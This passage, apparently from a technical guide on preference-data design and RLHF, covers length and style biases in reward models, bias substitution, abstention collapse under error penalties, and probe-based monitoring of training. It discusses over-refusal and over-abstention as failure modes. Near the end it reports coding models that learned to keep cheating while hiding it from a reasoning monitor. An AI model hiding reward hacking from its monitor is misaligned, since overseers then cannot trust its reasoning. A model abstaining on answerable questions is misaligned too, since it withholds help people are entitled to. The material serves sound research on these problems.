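The number of added pairs matters too. Suppose 1,000 pairs in a dataset differ in structure and the structured answer wins 655 of them. Adding 310 pairs in which it loses brings the count to 655 on each side. Adding more than that makes "avoid lists" the winning rule. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned on 750 pairs in which the list lost and 250 ordinary pairs, so avoiding lists was a good strategy during fine-tuning. They also had a model record whether each question asked for a list, and a team could use those records to add pairs in which the list wins because the user wanted one.

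A combined repair with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as the separate ones and lowered the RewardBench score by 0.9%. These tests all evaluated reward models, and nobody trained a policy on the repaired scores to see whether its answers got shorter or more specific.

### Balancing lengths without punishing completeness

The most obvious alternative is to balance the existing data. If the chosen answer is longer in 600 of 1,000 pairs and shorter in the rest, dropping 200 of those 600 leaves 400 pairs of each kind. Singhal and colleagues balanced more strictly, by the size of the length difference, so that a chosen answer was, for example, about 30 tokens longer as often as it was about 30 tokens shorter. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on test pairs and the correlation between its scores and length.

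| Dataset | Accuracy: original data | Accuracy: balanced | Correlation: original data | Correlation: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation between length and the label in two datasets, but the WebGPT reward model was then barely more accurate than chance. Some of that loss may be harmless, because a model that stops relying on length will score lower on test pairs where length still predicts the label. Discarding pairs also leaves less training data. On RLCD, the reward model kept nearly all of its length bias even though length no longer predicted the label overall. Other features correlated with length may have sustained the bias, or length may still have predicted the label within some types of prompt.

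Sometimes the longer answer wins because it is right. A user who asks for the capital of Peru needs one word, while one who asks how to file a tax return needs every step. If longer answers win 20% of the pairs about simple facts and 80% of those about procedures, the dataset is balanced overall, and the model should learn both imbalances. Forcing an even split within the tax questions would teach the model that leaving out steps does no harm. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) found that methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and make the resulting models worse.

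To separate padding from completeness, a team can write two kinds of pairs. An expansion pair compares a good answer with a longer version that adds only filler, and the team labels the shorter answer as better. A truncation pair compares a complete answer with a version that has parts missing, and the team labels the longer answer as better. With equal numbers of each, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" are both right on 50% of the pairs. To get every pair right, a model has to check whether the extra text adds anything.

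Soumik tested judges on such pairs, using 50 expansions about 2.8 times as long as the original answers and 25 truncations that kept about 40% of the text. In each column, a good score is zero or below for the expansions and near 100% for the truncations.

| Judge | Expansions: share preferring the longer answer, minus share preferring the shorter | Truncations: complete answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
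| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% |

GPT-4o was nearly neutral on the expansions, at −0.04. The truncations alone would have made all the judges look reliable, because a judge that always picks the longer answer also gets them right. The expansions show that Llama and the two Gemini models often reward filler. Claude's preference for short answers amounts to six of the 50 pairs, so it could be chance.

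Soumik didn't train anything on these pairs, and a team that does should watch for new shortcuts. An answer cut off after 40% of its sentences may stop abruptly, and a model could learn to penalize abrupt endings instead of missing content. Removing a necessary step from the middle and rewriting the text around the gap so that it reads smoothly would be a harder test. The filler should also come from several writers, so that its style doesn't become a cue.

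### Weighting pairs by their sensitivity to style

Instead of adding or dropping pairs, a team can reduce the influence of those that seem to teach the wrong lesson. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this while the reward model trains. Simple rules first produce versions of each chosen answer with less formatting, repetition or confident phrasing. If the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, a rule also shortens it. The reward model then scores these versions against the unchanged rejected answer, and the pair's weight in the loss is

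w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the chosen answer's lead, plus a penalty if the rejected answer overtakes it. Suppose a chosen answer leads by 1.2 points, and by 0.5 after the rules strip its headings. The change is 0.7, so the pair keeps a weight of only 0.3. If the lead had slipped just to 1.1, the weight would be 0.9.

They trained Qwen3 reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the human preference dataset HelpSteer3 and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard subset has misleading surface cues. Accuracy on that subset rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one, with almost no change on easy pairs. Weighting added 12% to 13% overhead to training. The smaller model was originally less accurate than guessing, as one would expect if it followed those cues, and the improvement brought it only to chance.

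The weights have to be updated as the model changes. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 73.1% when they updated the weights continually. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts yet, so weights calculated from it can't identify the pairs that will teach it those shortcuts.

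They also tried training directly on the edited answers, adding pairs in which the plainer version is still preferred to the rejected answer. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when the extra pairs were given more weight. The result doesn't contradict the repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, because there the edited answer had the unwanted trait and was the rejected one.

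Like balancing, DynaCF has trouble when an answer deserves its length. For ordinary conversations, an edited version needs to share only 55% of its tokens with the original, so the rules could remove something useful. A good reward model should then give the edited version a lower score, but DynaCF would treat the drop as a sign of a shortcut and give the pair less weight. A lower weight also can't reverse what a pair teaches. If every chosen answer in a dataset is the longer one, the model may learn to prefer longer answers more slowly, but weighting provides no evidence against that preference.

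### Correcting the reward model directly

All of these methods change what the reward model learns. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model, using a technique they call mechanistic reward shaping. They collect verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions and average the model's internal representations of each group. The difference between the averages is a direction p that stands for verbosity. Before the model computes a score from an answer's representation h, they remove the part that lies along p:

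h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p has length one, and p·h measures how far h points in that direction.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school math, comparing a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one, first at about 171 words and then padded to about 477. An older model, based on DeBERTa, favored padding, but several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far.

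A fixed penalty on length would make these newer models worse, whereas removing the direction works whether a model favors long or short answers. The correction shrank the gap between concise and padded answers in both cases. It also worked when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and win rates improved for four of the five models. On school math, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

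Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly after the correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the drop may be real. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models no worse than the originals, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points, which is the entire gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard.

This correction needs far fewer examples than retraining, and a team can apply it to someone else's reward model. However, it requires access to the model's internals and suits only traits that a single direction captures reasonably well, such as length and expressions of uncertainty. Removing the direction for sycophancy made the models less willing to agree with users, whether those users were right or wrong. A team that uses DPO could still benefit by relabeling its pairs with a corrected reward model.

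### When a length penalty creates another bias

Even a correction that works as intended can cause trouble elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: a team removes the reward for one surface trait, and the policy exploits another that goes with it. They demonstrated it in May 2026 with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and one of the newer Skywork reward models. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty for length,

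new reward = original reward − λ·(tokens/100)

and compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

The penalty shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed the same. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty (λ = 0) left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused these changes.

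One plausible explanation is that a policy penalized for length drops qualifications to save words. Many reward models already give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty, which makes qualifications especially easy to cut. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, however. Shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy directly, by leaving the model less room to recall facts before committing to an answer. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the run with a second penalty on unjustified confidence and checking whether accuracy recovers.

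A length penalty might also make a model more sycophantic. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy in their own training runs.

### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

Most teams would check a repaired reward model on a benchmark of existing answers, which is not enough to show how the repair will affect training. Even if the model's scores no longer rise with length and it still ranks the pairs correctly, its effect on the policy's new answers depends on which traits occur together in the starting model's writing. The benchmark can't show this because its answers came from other models or people.

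The proof by Lamparth and colleagues uses a simple case. A reward model gives equal credit for length, confidence and real quality, and the team removes the credit for length. Let c be the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's answers. The best policy's average quality then changes by

−c/β

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, c is positive and the repair lowers quality, because the old reward for length was also raising quality. If its longer answers tend to be rambling and wrong, c is negative and the repair helps. The same formula gives the change in confidence, with c as the correlation between length and confidence. When longer answers are the more cautious ones, that correlation is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident.

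If the starting model changes but the reward model, the repair and the benchmark don't, every benchmark score stays the same. But depending on the starting model, the repair may succeed, shift the bias to confidence or make answers worse. Adding more pairs to the benchmark doesn't help predict which will happen, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

In the proof, substitution means any change in the second trait, even a welcome one. The label fits the printed example poorly, since confidence falls along with length. The argument still holds, because reversing the sign of one correlation makes confidence rise and the proof works just as well.

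The one exception is when the benchmark's answers come from the starting model and β is known. A team can then estimate what the policy will do by giving more weight to the answers that training would favor. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting model rarely writes, since the sample will contain few of them.

Averaging over prompts can hide a failure too. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that fits a curve to scores against length and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, however, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before the correction. The same-prompt result is the one that matters, because training compares answers to the same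 prompt. Mechanistic reward shaping did better on this measure, but the two papers share several authors, and an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Testing the repaired policy

The remedy is to test the repaired reward on a policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using it to choose the best of several answers, or to run reinforcement learning briefly, with at least two starting models from different families. The team then compares answers from before and after the repair on length, correctness, and traits the repair didn't target, including at least confidence and sycophancy. It should also report the spread of the reward scores, because shrinking the scores acts like raising β and doesn't show up in ranking accuracy.

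These measurements can provably show whether a bias was removed or only moved elsewhere, but the proof rests on assumptions that are hard to meet in full. The team needs a trustworthy measure of real quality, which exists for trivia but not for advice or essays. It must also list the unwanted traits in advance, and a clean result covers only those traits. The proof compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history.

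Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve had evidence that policies improved but no tracking of other traits, and five, including mechanistic reward shaping, made policies worse in at least one setting. Lamparth and colleagues' proof that benchmarks fall short covers only corrections to a reward, including the implicit reward in DPO. They expect the same conclusion for repairs to the data but haven't proved it. Comparing policies before and after works for any kind of repair. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and *DynaCF* both rely on fixed pairs, so either method might have moved a bias unnoticed.

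A team that changes its preference pairs can compare the old and new sets by training a policy on each, starting from the same model. If the new policy writes shorter answers but gets more factual questions wrong, the team should review the pairs it dropped or added, starting with prompts that need a long answer, and restore some pairs in which the more complete answer wins.

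## Keeping hedging and abstention from winning by default

Training a model to write shorter answers can make it overconfident. One remedy is to add pairs in which the more cautious answer wins, but too many such pairs make caution a trivial policy. The model can qualify every claim or reply "I don't know" to every question, and labelers will often be right to prefer that to a confident mistake.

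### Hedging, abstention and refusal

Suppose a user asks when two countries signed a treaty. A hedged answer might be "Probably in the late 1860s, though accounts differ." An abstention would be "I don't know." A model abstains when it lacks the basis for a reliable answer, for example because the evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety refusal, by contrast, as declining because an answer would be unsafe, even if the model could give one.

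The remedies also differ, since a preference pair about killing a Python process doesn't teach a model which dates it knows. But refusal and abstention are not independent. When Lim and colleagues shifted the internal representations of three models away from abstention, the models also answered 72% to 100% of a set of harmful prompts. A team that trains its model to abstain less should therefore rerun its safety tests.

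Hedges are harder to score than answers or abstentions. *MARO* (2026) evaluates systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, including some questions that the reports can't answer. On those questions, one system seems to abstain correctly if evaluators count its hedges as abstentions, but to give confident, unsupported answers if they count them as answers. When a language model labeled whether systems had abstained, its labels matched human ones in only 45 of 80 cases, while a set of simple rules matched in 67. A team is better off giving hedges their own label than counting them as answers or abstentions.

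### How "I don't know" wins 60% of the pairs

Suppose a dataset pairs a model's answers to 1,000 factual questions with "I don't know", and 400 of the answers are correct. Raters prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Both preferences are sensible, but a policy that always abstains wins 600 of the 1,000 pairs.

The preference for abstaining is weak, as it is for refusals that win 60% of their pairs, but a low β magnifies it. At β = 0.1, a model that starts by abstaining 5% of the time and can't tell the questions apart would end up abstaining 75% of the time.

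Hedging can win in the same way. If each pair compares a plain answer with a hedged version of it, and raters prefer the plain one only when it is right, a policy that always hedges also wins 600 pairs. Reward models already tend to score vague answers higher, which would add to the advantage.

To fix this, the team chooses questions by whether the model can solve them. It keeps the 400 solvable questions, with the right answer as the chosen response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. It then adds only 400 of the questions the model can't solve, with "I don't know" chosen and a wrong answer rejected.

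| Policy | Pairs won, all 1,000 questions | Pairs won, 400 solvable and 400 unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 60% | 50% |
| Always answer | 40% | 50% |
| Answer only what the model can solve | 100% | 100% |

When abstaining and answering win equally often, training no longer pushes the model toward abstaining. As with refusals, the questions in the two halves also have to match in topic and wording, so a question about an obscure chemist's birth year needs to be paired with one about a famous chemist's birth year.

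### Finding out what the model can solve

The usual way to test whether a question is within a model's knowledge is to sample several answers and compare them with a reference answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 answers per question and counted a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if all 256 were wrong.

The model gets many questions right only some of the time. If it gets a question right in 40% of its attempts, and the team pairs each attempt with "I don't know", then "I don't know" wins 60% of the pairs for that question, however well the team has balanced the other pairs. The team may want this. Counting every pair equally treats a wrong answer as being as bad as a right one is good, which makes abstaining the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below one half. A team that cares more about errors can give λ times the weight to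 pairs in which a wrong answer loses. If q is the chance of being right, and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, answering is then better only if q > λ(1 − q), or q > λ/(1 + λ).

The labels apply only to one model at one time, because a larger model may know answers that a smaller one lacked, and a model can learn some of them during training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that preference data also introduce bad labels by mixing up models that cannot answer with models that can but choose "Unknown" because the prompt offers it. Checking whether the model can solve the question distinguishes the two cases.

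*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reviews several projects that built their data around what a model knows, including some that used DPO to train models to admit uncertainty. It lists excessive abstention as a known side effect. Wei and colleagues found a severe case when they reran R-Tuning, a supervised method that replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" on questions beyond the model's knowledge. They trained a Llama model with it on general-knowledge questions, then tested the model on school math. The original model had solved 83.0% of the problems, while the trained one solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. Abstention spread to another subject just as refusals do, so the solvable questions should come from many domains.

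### Answerable and unanswerable versions of one question

When the answer must come from documents in the prompt, a team can make a question unanswerable by removing the passage that supports the answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The answerable version of each question includes the supporting passage and nine irrelevant ones, while the unanswerable version includes ten irrelevant passages and leaves out the supporting passage and others on its topic. Four models responded to every version. An attempted answer beats an abstention in the answerable version and loses to it in the unanswerable one, so it's impossible to tell from the question's wording which should win.

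These pairs still contained a shortcut, because abstentions are much shorter than legal answers. Franzone and colleagues had a model rewrite the abstentions and other responses to match the length and structure of the preferred answers. The table shows how often two models ranked test pairs correctly.

| Training by DPO | Gemma 2 2B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
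| Legal pairs balanced for length | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Balanced legal pairs and general pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The models learned very little from the original pairs, and balancing the pairs improved results substantially. Some of the gain may be an artifact, since the benchmark appears to contain rewritten abstentions and a model could learn to recognize their style. Franzone and colleagues also measured only how the models rank finished answers, so it is not known whether the models abstain at the right times when they write their own answers.

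### The case for rewarding abstention

Teams accept some risk of excessive abstention because the alternative is a model that bluffs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep inventing facts partly because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

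OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and they want each question to state the penalty. Answering with a chance q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if

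q > λ/(1 + λ)

This is the same threshold as in the weighted pairs.

| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at q = 40% | Average score for answering at q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −2.30 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.00 | 0.50 |

(To get a threshold of 75%, the penalty has to be 3, not 2 as the 2025 paper has it.)

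With λ = 1, OpenAI's newer model scores −4 points per hundred questions and its older one −51. The rule puts them in the right order, but a model that answered nothing would score 0 and beat both. This hardly matters in a test, because nobody would deploy such a model. But if the rule is also the reward in training, the model can learn to answer nothing.

### How a penalty for errors can silence a model

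*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) showed that this can happen. The result is about reinforcement learning on the scoring rule, with a program grading the answers, and not about preference pairs.

Let v be a model's tendency to answer a question, so that it answers with probability p = σ(v), and let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the average score for answering. The model earns p·m on average, and training pushes v by the slope of that quantity:

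p(1 − p)·m

With λ = 4.5, a question the model gets right 95% of the time has m = 0.725, which pushes the model toward answering. A question it gets right 25% of the time has m = −3.125, which pushes it toward abstaining. If every question had its own v, training would raise v for the first question and lower it for the second, as intended.

But the model uses the same weights for every question, and part of its tendency to answer is shared across questions. Suppose 80 of every 100 training questions are hard and 20 are easy, and p starts the same for all of them. Using the figures above, the hard questions push the shared part down with a total force of 80 × 3.125 = 250, and the easy ones push it up with 20 × 0.725 = 14.5. The downward push is about 17 times as strong, so the model becomes less likely to answer easy questions too.

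A model that almost always abstains could recover by learning to tell easy questions from hard ones, but it answers too rarely to get many points for being right, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering, falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand.

The KL penalty ought to pull the model back toward its starting behavior, and here it fails. Its pull on v is

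β·p(1 − p)·(v₀ − v)

where v₀ is the starting value. This contains the same factor, so the pull fades exactly as fast as the reward signal does. In the example the average push per question is −2.355. At β = 0.01, the penalty balances it only after v has fallen by about 235, when a model that started by answering 99% of questions would answer with a probability of roughly 10^−100.

The total penalty for moving to abstention is also small. If a model starts by answering 99% of the time and ends up abstaining on everything, its divergence from the starting policy is ln 100, or 4.6. At β = 0.01, the penalty is less than 0.05 points, while abstaining avoids an average loss of more than 2 points. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty for total abstention infinite and keep the model answering a small share of questions, but standard RLHF doesn't do this.

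Che and colleagues prove that a simplified model collapses when three conditions hold: answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited signal of confidence, and abstaining is an option during training. If any one of these is missing, the model doesn't collapse.

### The collapse in real models

To test the prediction, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on trivia questions. The model's initial accuracy was 15% to 35% on each of the harder questions, which made up 80% of the set, and at least 90% on each of the rest. It had to begin its response with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could read p exactly.

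They then tested the models on 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.0 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When the researchers forced an answer, the models were still right 94% to 97% of the time, so they were abstaining on questions they could answer.

In an otherwise identical control run, the hard questions contributed no reward signal but still counted toward the KL penalty. The median stayed at 1.0 throughout in all three repetitions, which suggests that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 2 × 10^−10. The reward gradient in the control run was 108.

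In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 collapsed too, but later partly recovered. This model was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, it began to answer again. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still withheld many answers. In its control run, the probability rose to 0.93 within ten steps and never dipped. A late escape is consistent with the theory, but a team that stopped after 5,000 steps would have had a model that almost never answered.

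The experiments show that the mechanism is real, but not how common it is. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering every question would lose. They tested one family of models on short questions and never let the models abstain in their own words.

They also didn't test preference training, where the risk depends on the method. A reward model trained on the pairs described earlier could learn to give a right answer 2 points, "I don't know" 1 point and a wrong answer −3.5. Compared with "I don't know", a right answer then gains 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4.5, so reinforcement learning on those scores is the same problem with λ = 4.5. DPO should be less exposed. It trains on fixed pairs, so a pair in which the right answer beats "I don't know" keeps pushing the model to answer, even if it would rarely do so on its own. That push depends on the log-odds of answering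 and has no factor of p(1 − p).

### Runs that cut errors without collapsing

Wei and colleagues had already trained models on a similar rule with good results. Their method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
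|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as errors | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| DPO, third round with fresh pairs | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| DPO, fourth round | 52.9% | 33.9% | 13.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL more than halved errors while raising accuracy. The model abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer. DPO on a fixed set of pairs changed almost nothing, and repeating it with new pairs helped for three rounds before results got worse. Wei and colleagues also gave abstentions half a point, which reduced errors to 15.8% but raised abstentions to 33.7%.

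Che and colleagues see no contradiction between TruthRL's result and their own. TruthRL's penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, and a model with retrieved documents may be right often enough that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The Llama model did give more right answers than wrong ones before training. They apply the same reasoning to TIAR, another method from 2026. They add that average reward also rises toward zero while a model is collapsing, so a rising curve in a short run doesn't rule out collapse.

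The low penalty also matters for a technical reason. TruthRL uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If one response answers and all the others abstain, this division gives the answer the same weight whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9, so the threshold for answering becomes 50% for any λ. At λ = 4.5, the model would then learn to answer questions it gets right 60% of the time, which the rule was meant to discourage. At λ = 1, the threshold is already 50%, so the division doesn't change it.

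One of Wei and colleagues' experiments did collapse. When they replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. This fits Che and colleagues' account, because a strict grader marks many good answers as wrong, which can make answering score worse on average than abstaining.

The results without retrieved documents fit it less well. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained only for accuracy answered nearly everything and got 35.3% right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything clearly lost points. The TruthRL version became too cautious, with accuracy falling from 30.6% to 24.9%, yet it still answered a third of the questions and got three quarters of those right. Perhaps a model that abstains in free text can separate easy questions from hard ones sooner than one with a single answer-or-refuse token. *Abstain-R1* (2026)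 also reports better abstention on unanswerable questions after reinforcement learning, using a 3-billion-parameter model that explains what is missing when it abstains. The collapse is therefore a risk to check for but not a certainty.

### Answering every question and reporting confidence

Che and colleagues' repair takes the option to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

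α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies the threshold only once the model is in use, by withholding answers whose confidence is below, say, 82%.

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated probabilities match results. On average, it pushes c toward q with a gradient of 2(q − c), which doesn't shrink when the model is cautious. The first term is needed because, with the Brier score alone, the model could raise its score on hard questions by getting worse at them. A model with accurate confidence scores 1 − q + q², which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 0.91 at q = 0.1. With α = 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the model scores higher when it is right more often. Che and colleagues show that α has to be greater than 1.

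On the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage (the share of questions it would answer in use) rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model, again in a single run, ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The confidence came from a small extra layer that reads the model's internal state, so these runs don't show whether a model could learn to state reliable confidence in words.

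Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, also use a threshold outside the model to decide when it should abstain. They train a small network to estimate how likely a model is to get a math problem right while it is still working, and they stop the model when the estimate falls below the threshold. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time. When the threshold made it abstain on 90% of attempts, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for simpler methods. Developers can change the threshold without retraining.

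A team could avoid rewarding blanket abstention by leaving "I don't know" out of its preference pairs and comparing answers only with other answers. The pairs also wouldn't teach the model to abstain, so this works only if the team has a reliable confidence estimate to apply afterward.

### Testing for over-abstention

A test of abstention, like a test of refusal, needs two rates. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the abstention rate as the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and the over-abstention rate as the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

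AbstentionBench covers the widest range, with 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing information and answers nobody knows (*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 2026). Each dataset also contains answerable questions, so a model that always abstains can't score well. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) matches answerable and unanswerable items more closely. It asks each multiple-choice question about Arctic science twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with a wrong option in its place. Both versions let the model abstain.

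Averaging scores over answerable and unanswerable questions can hide differences between systems. In *MARO*, two systems scored slightly higher than a third on the 90 answerable questions but slightly lower over all 100, because the third gave clean refusals on the ten unanswerable ones. None of these gaps was statistically significant.

Another way to detect over-abstention is to ask the same questions with and without the option to abstain. *FinCutBench* (2026) did this in November 2026 with 1,800 multiple-choice questions on financial events from January to September of that year.

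| Model | Right when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 69.9% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong when it answered, but it answered fewer than 4% of the questions. Its forced score implies that it could answer about 38% of them without guessing, assuming it guessed at random among the four options on the rest. Some of those answers may have been too uncertain to rely on, and a model should be careful about recent events that its training data barely cover. Even so, at λ = 1 it would have scored 7.6 points per hundred questions by answering all of them, compared with 3.4 for answering so few.

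Other current models have the opposite fault of guessing when they should abstain. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answer from the options on several benchmarks and counted how often models still chose one of the wrong ones. The Qwen models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 17% to 54% depending on the benchmark. A team should measure how often its starting model has each fault before writing any pairs, because the same "I don't know" examples that help a model that always guesses could make one that already abstains too much stop answering.

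## Detecting collapse during training

Even a well-balanced dataset can produce a model that refuses, pads or abstains too much, because the result also depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps. The usual training curves often don't show this, so the team needs to test the model on the same prompts throughout the run and read its responses.

### What to test, and how often

Before training, the team fixes five sets of probe prompts and keeps them, along with close variants, out of the training data.

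| Probe set | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusal rate, refusal probability | Either one falls |
| Borderline prompts | Refusal rate, refusal probability | Either one rises |
| Ordinary requests | Refusal probability, answer length, hedging rate, variety | Answers grow longer, vaguer or more alike |
| Questions the starting model can solve | Coverage, accuracy, hedging rate | Coverage falls or hedging rises |
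| Unanswerable questions | Abstention rate, hedging rate | Confident answers become more common |

The refusal probability is the chance that the model starts a refusal, which the team can estimate by adding up the first-token probabilities of common refusal openings. It gives an earlier warning than the refusal rate because, if the team always takes the most probable token, the model may still answer a prompt after its refusal probability rises from 2% to 45%, and the refusal rate stays at zero. Lu, Xu and colleagues saw the refusal probability rise on ordinary questions that their smallest model still answered.

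To measure variety, the team can count how many answers to 100 unrelated prompts start with the most common five-word opening. For each set, it should also log the distance from the starting model, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers y that the current model writes.

The test settings can distort all of these figures. Menezes and colleagues first limited answers to 512 tokens, but doubled the limit because it cut off up to 32% of answers. A limit that is too low would hide growth in answer length. The prompts must also use the format the model was trained on. In a small test of four questions, an intermediate version of the Manacá model gave its tokens an average probability of 0.66 in its training format and 0.35 in chat formats it wasn't trained on. In one of those chat formats, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo.

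The team runs all five sets before training and then at about 20 planned checkpoints. It needs more frequent checks early in training, because the models Che and colleagues trained stopped answering easy questions within ten steps. Running a set of 20 solvable questions every step or two is enough to catch a collapse that severe. A model that normally abstains on 5% of such questions will abstain on five or more in only 0.3% of checks, while a model that abstains on half will do so in 99% of them.

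The team should write its stopping rules before the run. It might pause training if refusals of borderline prompts set off the alarm described below, if refusals of harmful prompts fall below 90%, or if coverage drops by ten points. It would then return to the last checkpoint that passed, read the answers and repair the data.

The training team should not add the probe results to the reward. Wang and colleagues warn that a measure used in training comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward itself. In an experiment they describe, developers trained coding models against a monitor of their written reasoning, and the models learned to keep cheating without revealing it in that reasoning. Choosing a checkpoint by its probe results applies much weaker pressure, but the final model still needs to be tested on new prompts.

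### Why training curves can look healthy

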